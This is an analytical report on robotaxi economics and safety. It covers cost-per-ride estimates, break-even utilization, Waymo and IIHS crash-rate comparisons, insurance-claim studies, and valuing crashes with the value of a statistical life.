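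The most careful count of that labor is by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*. They built separate cost models, item by item, for a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service. To find out who does the work, they observed commercial robotaxi services, interviewed 27 experts on operations and regulation, and searched archival documents. Nurullaeva also wrote programs to collect data from existing taxi companies, according to GW Engineering's *Rethinking the Road* (2024).

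They found that labor remains a large cost for robotaxis, but a robotaxi service still costs less to operate than a traditional taxi service. Whether a company can compete depends most on how heavily it uses its cars and how far each one drives in a year. Costs are also very sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number is low, though companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly.

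Both of those last results can hold because the saving per car shrinks as each staffed post covers more cars. One post staffed around the clock at $40 an hour costs $960 a day. That comes to $192 per car if the post covers five cars, $96 if it covers ten, $48 if it covers 20, and $24 if it covers 40. Going from five cars to ten saves $96 per car, while going from 20 to 40 saves only $24. A small fleet therefore has very high labor costs per car, and a company with a few thousand cars has probably already made most of the saving. Kaplan and colleagues warn that further staff cuts have to be weighed against the effects on passengers and workers.

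They estimate that if all the work moved from taxis to robotaxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57 to 76 percent, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. If average pay rose by 25 percent (an invented figure), the frontline wage bill would fall by 46 to 70 percent, so a substantial part of it would remain.

However, traditional taxi companies pay for dispatchers and dedicated cars, while an Uber driver may use a family car for a few hours in the evening. A robotaxi can therefore be cheaper to run than a traditional taxi and still cost more than the ride-hailing trip it replaces.

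The remaining daily costs are depots and chargers, insurance (which pays for part of the harm from crashes), and the mapping, software upkeep and management needed to run the service. The figures for these in the table are round guesses, chosen so that the total matches the invented robotaxi that cost $320 a day with 20 rides.

| Item | Cost per car per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | $72 | $100,000 price, five-year life, 10% return |
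| Staff | $96 | one post at $40 an hour for every ten cars |
| Depot, chargers and parking | $30 | guess |
| Insurance | $27 | guess |
| Mapping, software upkeep and management | $35 | guess |
| Total (A) | $260 | |

With 20 trips a day, each trip bears $13 of the daily cost and adds $3 of its own, for a total of $16.

### Building up the cost of a human-driven ride

Much of an Uber driver's time is unpaid. A four-mile ride at 15 miles an hour takes 16 minutes, but the driver might also spend ten minutes waiting for the request and four driving to the passenger. If the driver could earn $18 an hour elsewhere, that half hour is worth $9. Counting only the 16 minutes with a passenger aboard would give $4.80.

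Pay figures often leave out waiting time too. Under Proposition 22, which California voters passed in 2020, app companies must guarantee drivers 120 percent of the local minimum wage, plus a mileage allowance, but only for the time between accepting a ride and finishing it. San Francisco's minimum wage rose to $19.18 in July 2025, which makes the guarantee about $23 an hour. The driver above, who waits a third of the time, is therefore guaranteed about $15 for each hour on the road, before mileage.

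Drivers' waiting time also makes the cost of human-driven rides depend on the number of robotaxis. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the driver-data company Gridwise, which found that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other things may have caused part of that decline. But if robotaxis take customers and drivers' average wait for a request grows from 10 to 15 minutes, each remaining Uber ride uses another $1.50 of the driver's time, even if the fare does not change.

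A common shortcut for estimating the cost of the car is the Internal Revenue Service's deduction rate for business driving, which was 67 cents a mile for 2024, as *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) notes. At that rate, a ride that takes seven miles of driving in all would cost $4.69. The rate includes fixed costs such as insurance and registration, so it suits someone who bought the car to drive for Uber. Someone who would own the car anyway spends less. The agency's rate for medical travel, which covers only costs that vary with mileage, was 21 cents a mile that year, which would put the same ride at $1.47. Neither rate was designed for taxis, but the true figure is probably somewhere between them.

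Only the part of the platform's commission that it spends on providing the ride counts as a cost. If Uber keeps $5 of a fare and spends $4 of it on insurance, customer support, computing and card fees, the cost is $4 and the other dollar is profit. If we guess $4 for this ride and leave out ride taxes, the ride costs between 9.00 + 1.47 + 4.00 = $14.47 and 9.00 + 4.69 + 4.00 = $17.69.

### How the answer changes with trips per car

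The cost of a robotaxi ride depends more on the number of trips a day than on the price of the car. The second column below uses the $260 daily cost. The third assumes a $50,000 car instead of a $100,000 one, which lowers the daily cost to $224. According to Social Capital, Goldman Sachs expects a price close to $50,000 by 2030.

| Paid trips per car per day | Cost per trip, $100,000 car | Cost per trip, $50,000 car |
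|---|---|---|
| 10 | $29.00 | $25.40 |
| 15 | $20.33 | $17.93 |
| 20 | $16.00 | $14.20 |
| 25 | $13.40 | $11.96 |
| 30 | $11.67 | $10.47 |

At 20 trips a day, halving the price of the car saves $1.80 a trip, the same as adding a little over three trips a day. Platform Aeronaut goes further, arguing that utilization, or how intensively a company uses its cars, "matters more than autonomy itself."

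The break-even number of trips follows from setting the two costs equal. If K₀ is the cost of the human-driven ride, the robotaxi breaks even at

n = A / (K₀ − v).

With A at $260 and v at $3, this is 260 / 14.69, or about 18 trips a day, compared with a driver who bought a car for the job, and 260 / 11.47, or about 23 trips a day, compared with a driver who would own the car anyway.

Waymo's actual number of daily trips per car is uncertain because the company keeps its fleet sizes private, as Herger (2026) points out in *4 Million Trips Per Month*. Dividing 500,000 rides a week by Hale's 3,000 cars gives 24 trips per car per day. Dividing by the 4,488 vehicles in the November recall filings gives 16, though some of those cars may not yet carry passengers. If FutureSearch's highest estimate of 700,000 rides a week is right, each car in the larger fleet makes 22 trips a day. On the assumptions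 above, a ride costs $19.25 at 16 trips a day and $13.83 at 24, so Waymo could be above or below the break-even point.

Published utilization rates do not resolve this, partly because analysts define them differently. Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization* puts Waymo's rate at roughly 35 percent and says it needs to move toward 55 percent for the company to become fully profitable. The 35 percent cannot be the share of miles driven with a passenger aboard, which was about 52 percent in California in the third quarter. It also does not fit easily as a share of the whole day, because 20 rides of 17 minutes fill less than six hours, or 24 percent. It may be a share of the hours when a car is available. An analyst needs to know what such a rate is a percentage of before using it in a cost model.

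Raising the number of trips per car also has drawbacks. With fewer cars, people wait longer at busy times, and discounts at quiet times will attract some people who would have walked. Cars that make more trips a day also wear out sooner, so a cost estimate for 30 trips a day should assume a shorter life than one for 15. The table above does not make this adjustment.

### What earlier forecasts missed

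In 2019 General Motors, which then owned the robotaxi company Cruise, said that ride-hailing cost about $3 a mile and that removing the driver would cut this to about $1, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). The same article reports a less favorable estimate by the researchers Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car because it would carry passengers less of the time than carmakers assumed. Their 2020 paper put the cost at no less than $1.58 a mile. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

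Academic models from Switzerland were closer to the carmakers' view. Bösch and colleagues (2018) estimated that automation would reduce the cost of a city taxi from 2.73 to 0.41 Swiss francs per passenger-kilometer. They included cleaning and fleet management, which many earlier studies had ignored, and found that these would be a substantial part of the remaining cost. Becker and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to cities around the world and found that automation saves much more where wages are high. Similarly, *Here at Last the Evolution of the Robotaxi*, from the consultancy BCG, forecasts that most robotaxis will be in large, high-wage cities for at least a decade.

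One common error was to underestimate empty driving. Robohub's *Breaking down robotaxi economics* assumed that only 15 percent of miles would be driven without a passenger, and that the cars could often wait in free parking. A 4.25-mile ride takes five miles of driving at 15 percent, but 8.2 miles at California's 47.9 percent. The extra driving adds about $1.20 a ride at the article's figure of 38 cents a mile for a Prius, excluding parking. It would add more for a car full of sensors, which costs a good deal more per mile.

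At $1.58 a mile, the average California ride would cost under $7. The $16 estimate above equals $3.76 for each mile with a passenger aboard. That is more than General Motors' figure for a ride with a driver, though inflation accounts for part of the difference.

Cheaper cars may bring costs closer to the forecasts. Social Capital estimates that a Tesla costs roughly $25,000. By the same formula, that comes to $18 a day instead of $72, which saves $2.71 a trip at 20 trips a day. But the Teslas in Obi's San Francisco surveys still had a safety driver. At $25 an hour for 12 hours, the driver would cost $300 a day, more than five times what the cheaper car saves.

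Baidu, the Chinese internet company, gave 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, according to Sacra. It benefits from China's inexpensive electric cars and sensors, and in 2024 it put the price of its RT6 robotaxi at about $28,000. In late 2025 it said that its service in Wuhan was breaking even on each vehicle. That is encouraging for robotaxis, since taxi fares in Wuhan are far below those in San Francisco. But staff and land also cost less there, and breaking even per vehicle usually leaves out research and head-office expenses.

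### Whether to count past development spending

Companies have spent many billions of dollars developing robotaxis, and the cost per ride depends heavily on how an analyst spreads that money across rides. Suppose development cost $20 billion and investors want a 10 percent annual return on it indefinitely. At 500,000 rides a week, that return adds $77 to the cost of each ride. If Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 cars and each makes 20 trips a day, the same return adds $13.70.

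When a rider is choosing a car, or a city is deciding whether to let a fleet operate, past development spending should be left out of the cost. That money has been spent whatever they decide. Spending that must continue for the service to run, such as fixing software and updating maps, belongs in the daily cost. So does any new work that a particular city requires, as long as the company has not yet done it. Past development spending does matter when judging whether developing robotaxis was a good use of money.

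The quarterly loss at Other Bets grew by $620 million in a year, according to Hong, but the division's accounts combine these kinds of spending, so the growth does not show that each ride loses money. An estimate built up from cars, staff and trips avoids this problem if it treats both services alike. Uber also spent billions on software and discounts before it made a profit, so an estimate that includes Waymo's past spending in the cost of its rides should do the same for Uber.

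## Measuring the difference in crashes

Insurance premiums cover only part of the harm that crashes do. To price the rest, an analyst first has to measure how often each kind of car crashes and how badly. Safety is the largest benefit that robotaxi companies promise to people outside the car, so a mistake at this step can reverse the answer.

### How to compare crash rates

The basic method is to divide crashes by miles for robotaxis and for human drivers on comparable roads, then compare the two rates. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same places. The robotaxis' rate was 82 percent lower than that estimate.

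To calculate the crash rate of human drivers, the analyst should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There was one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. Their crash rate should therefore equal that of a robotaxi that drove 100 miles before hitting somebody else's car. American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so counting crashes would understate the human rate by over 40 percent.

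The benchmark crash rate also has to come from the places where the robotaxis drive. As an invented example, suppose human drivers crash eight times per million miles downtown and once per million miles in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.7 crashes per million miles, but a robotaxi fleet that does 80 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 6.6. If the fleet crashes once per million miles, its rate is 85 percent below that benchmark but only 41 percent below the human average. Waymo makes this adjustment by splitting each county into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drove there. It also leaves out freeways and human-driven vehicles other than passenger cars.

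The human and robotaxi crashes being compared must also be similar in severity. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, which until June 2025 required them to report almost any contact. In 41 percent of the collisions that Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about such a collision. Waymo therefore restricts its main comparison to crashes that injured or killed someone or set off an airbag, because police records usually include these.

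The federal government estimates that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises its injury benchmark by 47 percent. This correction is a national average and could be wrong for San Francisco. But without it, Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark overall and 85 percent fewer in San Francisco. Waymo doesn't make this correction to its serious-injury and airbag benchmarks.

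Finally, chance can make a small count misleading. Statisticians usually treat crashes as rare, independent events and use the Poisson distribution to find which long-run rates are consistent with a given count. Waymo's published rates imply three crashes with a serious injury or death through June 2026, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. At 95 percent confidence, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent. This range accounts only for chance, and an error in the human benchmark would add to the uncertainty.

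### Waymo's own figures

The table shows how many fewer crashes Waymo's cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The March figures come from Waymo's spring release and the June figures from its latest one. Waymo publishes rates for San Francisco but not the number of crashes avoided there, so the last two columns are its rates multiplied by its Bay Area mileage.

| Outcome | All cities, through March 2026 | All cities, through June 2026 | San Francisco, through March | San Francisco, through June |
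|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles | 220.6 million | 271.3 million | 67.1 million | 82.4 million |
| Serious injury or death | 47 fewer (94%) | 55 fewer (95%) | about 27 fewer (93%) | about 31 fewer (94%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 305 fewer (82%) | 357 fewer (82%) | about 122 fewer (85%) | about 133 fewer (84%) |
| Any reported injury | 707 fewer (82%) | 841 fewer (82%) | about 440 fewer (90%) | about 498 fewer (90%) |

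San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles but 59 percent of the injury crashes avoided. This is because Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate is higher in San Francisco, at 0.67, than in Phoenix, at 0.56. The estimated safety benefit in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on whether 6.71 is right.

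Published counts for the same period differ slightly. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives 45 fewer serious crashes and 306 fewer airbag crashes through March, while Waymo's site gives 47 and 305. The benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco also fell from 7.25 to 6.71 between the two releases. This could be because Waymo's newest miles were in quieter parts of the Bay Area, or because the human data was revised.

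Waymo has also changed its methods several times. In October 2024 it began weighting the benchmark by location and counting injuries of unknown severity. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) said it would stop comparing the category of crashes with any property damage, however minor, because new federal rules no longer required companies to report all the minor ones. Recalculating old figures with the current method is therefore a better way to track the trend than comparing the figures as first published.

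The two latest releases imply that Waymo's cars had about 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles they drove between April and June 2026. That is 0.53 per million miles, somewhat lower than their earlier average, so there is no sign that growth has made them less safe.

The main peer-reviewed version of this analysis, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the reduction in serious injuries at 85 percent. According to Waymo's summary, there were 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82 percent fewer involving cyclists, 82 percent fewer involving motorcyclists, and 96 percent fewer at intersections. These four percentages are almost the same in the latest data, which cover nearly five times as many miles. That would be surprising if the early results had been luck.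 Reviewers check a paper's methods, but Waymo employees did this analysis, so it is not independent of the company.

### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, published an outside analysis titled *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers began with 1,692 federal records of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 that involved self-driving cars from any company. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two with unusable descriptions, leaving 736.

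The researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain by someone who then left the scene. They classed 80 crashes as reportable and 79 as maybe reportable, and counted both groups. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159 crashes, including 64 that happened over about 50 million miles with no human driver.

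Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways. The table gives the resulting rates per million miles.

| Area | All crashes: Waymo | All crashes: humans | Difference | Injury crashes: Waymo | Injury crashes: humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
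| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0 | 1.42 | −100% |
| Total | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The reduction in all crashes combined could be anywhere from 60 to 75 percent when only chance is taken into account. The estimates for smaller categories are much less certain. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, and so is the finding that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Only collisions with cyclists were noticeably more frequent for Waymo, at 19 percent above the human rate. That estimate is based on three collisions, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62 percent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's own count, which covers over five times as many miles, has nine injury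 crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had about 65.

Teoh and colleagues regard their count as conservative because the federal records show police involvement in only 68 percent of the crashes they classed as reportable and 42 percent of those they classed as maybes. But the records also show it in 16 percent of the 577 crashes they classed as not reportable. In total, police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the count for those cars rises from 64 to about 83, and the overall reduction in crashes falls from 68 to 59 percent. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so 83 is probably too high, but the method does not clearly overstate Waymo's crashes.

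### Why the San Francisco figures differ

The 35 percent figure covers all crashes that someone would report to the police, while Waymo's 90 percent covers only injuries. The institute's San Francisco figure for injury crashes alone is 76 percent, so the overall figure is low because of crashes in which nobody was hurt.

It also probably understates Waymo's advantage, because California's police records omit many crashes that cause only property damage. Waymo said it stopped displaying police-reported crashes for this reason, and Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the 35 percent.

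The institute's own numbers support that explanation. For each injury crash, human drivers in the San Francisco area had only 0.9 police-reported crashes without a recorded injury. The figure was 1.3 in Los Angeles, 1.5 in Austin and 2.5 in Phoenix, though Arizona also requires reports of crashes with less damage. Bay Area drivers are unlikely to be so much better at avoiding minor crashes while injuring people about as often as Phoenix drivers. If San Francisco's records had the same ratio as Los Angeles's, Waymo's reduction would be 47 percent. With Phoenix's ratio, it would be 65 percent. The estimate is also uncertain because Waymo had only 25 of these crashes in San Francisco, a count consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 4 to 58 percent.

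The injury rates behind the 76 percent and 90 percent figures are very different. The institute's human benchmark for San Francisco is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's is 6.71. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains most of the remaining factor of 3.6, because the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo used the San Francisco streets where its cars drive most. Waymo also counts more injury crashes involving its own cars (0.67 per million miles against 0.31), partly because it includes minor injuries that the institute's researchers judged nobody would report.

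This disagreement greatly affects a cost comparison, because the money saved depends on how many crashes are avoided, not on what percentage. A million robotaxi miles in San Francisco avoid about six injury crashes by Waymo's figures and about one by the institute's.

For a ride within the city, Waymo's approach to geography is better, since an Uber making the same trip would cross the same intersections. But traffic estimates for small areas may be unreliable, and many of the extra crashes in Waymo's count probably involve minor injuries. An analyst should try both figures and value the crashes by severity.

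The comparison least favorable to Waymo uses its higher crash rate and the institute's lower benchmark. This is unfair to Waymo because it compares driving in a dense city with driving across a whole region and ignores unreported human crashes. Even so, Waymo's cars have 47 percent fewer injury crashes in this comparison.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

Comparing insurance claims avoids some of these problems. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which people make when they believe someone else should pay for their loss. These claims do not require a police report, and they partly reflect who was responsible.

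Over its first 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a later study of 25.3 million miles found 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims.

The later study also compared Waymo's cars with only human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which tests whether Waymo has fewer claims just because its cars are newer than most. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Those figures imply that people in the newer cars had only about 14 to 20 percent fewer claims than drivers in general, so the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

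### Other objections

**The benchmark covers all drivers, not Uber drivers specifically.** This is a serious gap because people usually compare a robotaxi with an Uber. Ride-hailing drivers may be sober more often than the average driver, but they also watch an app and work long hours. Waymo says no public data cover ride-hailing drivers' mileage and their crashes across a wide range of severities.

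Earlier research in San Francisco does not settle how often ride-hailing drivers crash. It estimated one crash per 15,414 miles and one with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,027 miles. But it assumed that any impact at 5 mph or more carried that risk, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticizes choices in its method that made human drivers' crash rate look higher. If Uber drivers have 30 percent fewer injury crashes than average, Waymo's advantage over them is 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

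Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars keep to city roads that the company has mapped in advance. This limits how far the results apply to other places, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the benchmark comes from the same cities.

Time of day could also affect the comparison, since robotaxis do much of their driving late at night, when human crash rates are highest. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) adjusts for this using 127 million Waymo miles. People driving at the same places and times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes (range 77 to 88 percent) and 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (78 to 100 percent).

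*From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides crash benchmarks for human drivers on freeways, but Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Because its driverless cars are banned from California's freeways, it will take longer to accumulate enough.

**Other drivers cause most of the crashes.** Waymo and the institute both count every crash, whoever was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the robotaxi was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. This suggests that it drives well, but a measure of social cost should include all 64. If a distracted driver runs into the back of a robotaxi, people are still hurt, and the crash might not have happened if the robotaxi hadn't been there. Fault matters later, when working out who pays.

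Robotaxis might also cause crashes by braking abruptly, so that other vehicles hit them from behind. Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and Waymo's rate of them is only 48 percent lower than that of human drivers. However, the institute found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into the back of human-driven cars, although chance could explain that difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, whereas human-driven cars were struck as often as they struck others.

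**A robotaxi can cause a crash without touching anyone.** If it stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo's comparison leaves the crash out. Police records also leave out human-driven cars that were not hit, so the comparison treats robotaxis and human-driven cars the same way. But no one knows whether robotaxis cause more or fewer of these crashes than people do. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no crash, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stopped robotaxi.

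The institute's researchers are independent, but they relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Outright falsification is unlikely to explain the results. To hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers, Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold or conceal over 800 injury crashes, and the injured people and their lawyers would have strong reasons to make those crashes public.

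The wording of the descriptions is a more realistic concern. Jang used a language model to classify them. In 18 of 241 crashes that the federal data list as causing an injury, the description omitted the injury and the model classified the crash as too minor to report. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Judgments about who hit whom are therefore less reliable than counts of airbag deployments and injuries, which the companies must report separately.

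**Part of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes may come from empty cars, which have no passengers to injure.** In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Of the crashes with an empty car, 19 percent caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45 percent of those with an occupied one. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 81 percent. Jang likewise estimated that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in crash severity between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer about the injury rate per mile, but it does not account for the extra miles.

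David Zipper objects to those extra miles. A car with 18 percent of the human crash rate reduces crashes only if each mile it drives replaces more than 0.18 miles of human driving. A robotaxi trip that replaces a trip by Uber or private car easily meets this condition, but one that replaces a walk adds crashes, however little it adds to the city's traffic. Waymo is therefore mistaken when it says it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes, and Zipper is right about some trips.

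### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are rare enough that even a large fleet takes years to produce evidence about them. The human drivers in the institute's study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over the roughly 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the study. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

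If a fleet has fatal crashes at the same rate as human drivers, the probability that it drives M million miles without one is e^(−M/45). This probability falls to 5 percent at about 136 million miles, so a fleet with no fatal crashes over that distance is probably safer than human drivers. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites an older estimate of 300 million miles, which is higher because it used national figures and required 99 percent confidence.

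But a safer fleet will still be in some fatal crashes, if only because other drivers hit its cars. The table therefore gives approximately how far such a fleet must drive to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at 95 percent confidence, that it has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 290 million |
| 50% | 880 million |
| 20% | 6.5 billion |

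These distances assume that the average for the four urban areas applies to the streets where robotaxis drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. If human drivers kill fewer people per mile on such streets, robotaxis will need to drive farther to show an improvement.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it reports three crashes through June that caused serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal, unless some are missing because Waymo had not yet obtained the police report. A count of zero or one would be good evidence that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes, since a fleet that matched the human rate would have less than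 a 2 percent chance of having so few. A count of two or three would not be enough. Waymo says it has too few miles to reach a conclusion. Its cars were covering more than four million miles a week (Waymo 2026), so the total has probably passed 350 million by now.

Until there is more evidence, an analyst can only infer the effect on deaths from other results. The large reduction in serious injuries suggests that deaths have fallen too. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But a company's simulation of its own product is weak evidence, and simulating past crashes cannot show what new kinds of fatal crash the system might cause. An analyst could reasonably calculate the value of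 the change in deaths twice, once assuming deaths fall as much as serious injuries and once assuming a smaller reduction.

### What is known about other companies

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and the other companies in the study did not, so the institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. For Zoox, the researchers found 53 crashes through 2024, ten of them serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police. None of the ten happened in driverless operation, so they are weak evidence about the robotaxis Zoox now runs.

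Tesla has published crash rates for years, but only for cars supervised by a human driver. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) notes that researchers have to rely on these voluntary figures because no independent ones exist. There seems to be no comparable study of Tesla's robotaxis, though the fleet is large enough for one. If it kept up its best weekly pace of 558,000 miles for six months, human drivers covering the same distance in Austin would have about 34 airbag crashes, going by Waymo's benchmark. That would be plenty to detect a large difference in either direction, if Tesla released its mileage by location and full crash reports.

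The record of General Motors' Cruise shows why we can't assume that other companies' cars crash at Waymo's rate. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars had 32 crashes that someone might have reported to the police, compared with 25 for Waymo's, even though Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. The researchers thought the robotaxi was or might have been the main contributor in 22 percent of Cruise's driverless crashes and 16 percent of Waymo's. The difference between those percentages could be chance, and without Cruise's mileage we can't tell how much worse its crash rate was. One of Cruise's cars also dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, which helped end the program.

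A study of "driverless cars" can easily end up covering only Waymo. Jang found that companies describe the type of driver differently on the federal crash form. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise listed a remote operator. A search for "none" from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 crashes involving Waymo's cars and one involving another company's. For a ride with Tesla or Zoox, an analyst should start by assuming the human crash rate, then test how much the answer changes if the cars crash much less often or somewhat more often.

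## Putting a money value on crashes

To weigh fewer crashes against a more expensive car, an analyst has to express both in dollars. Some of the harm results in bills, such as those for a hospital stay or a new bumper, but most of it is pain, disability and death, which have no market price.

### What crashes cost

In a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) put the economic cost of that year's crashes at $340 billion. The crashes killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles. Property damage was the largest part of the cost, at $115 billion, because minor crashes are so common. Lost paid work came to $75 billion, lost housework and childcare to $31 billion, and medical care to $31 billion. Delay, wasted fuel and pollution from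 the resulting traffic congestion cost $36 billion, and most of the rest was spent on lawyers and insurance administration.

Counting only economic costs undervalues death. Medical care for someone who dies in a crash averages $17,289, compared with $363,229 for a survivor with critical injuries. Adding lost work raises the cost of a death to $1.6 million, but on that measure a retired person's death costs far less than that of a 30-year-old with a salary.

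When Blincoe and colleagues included lost quality of life, their estimate of the cost of crashes in 2019 rose from $340 billion to $1.37 trillion. Three quarters of the larger figure is therefore the value placed on lost quality of life, which has to be estimated because no one is billed for it.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a safety feature cuts each buyer's risk of death by one in 100,000, and 100,000 people would each pay $142 for it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average the feature would save one of them. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would accept for certain death.

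That is also the current figure of the US Department of Transportation (USDOT). USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million in 2012. Researchers estimate such values from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs and the prices they pay for safety products. Blincoe and colleagues mention estimates from a few million dollars to over $30 million. USDOT recommends testing values 40 percent below and above its own, currently $8.5 million and $19.9 million.

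Adding all the economic costs of a death to the value of a statistical life would count some lost income twice, because people who pay to avoid dying are partly protecting their own future income. Blincoe and colleagues estimated the economic costs of a death in 2019 at $1.6 million, but they put its full harm at $11.3 million, only $0.4 million more than the value of a statistical life they started from.

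Older studies of robotaxis can differ greatly from current practice in how they value crashes. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* (2018) valued a fatal crash at about $1.5 million, which is roughly the economic costs alone.

### Values for injuries

Government economists value an injury as a fraction of a statistical life. The fractions below come from *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) by FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses. The economic costs come from Blincoe and colleagues.

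| Medical severity | Fraction of a statistical life | Value at $14.2 million | Economic cost per person, 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | $19,344 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | $71,419 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | $280,726 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | $675,727 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | $979,328 |
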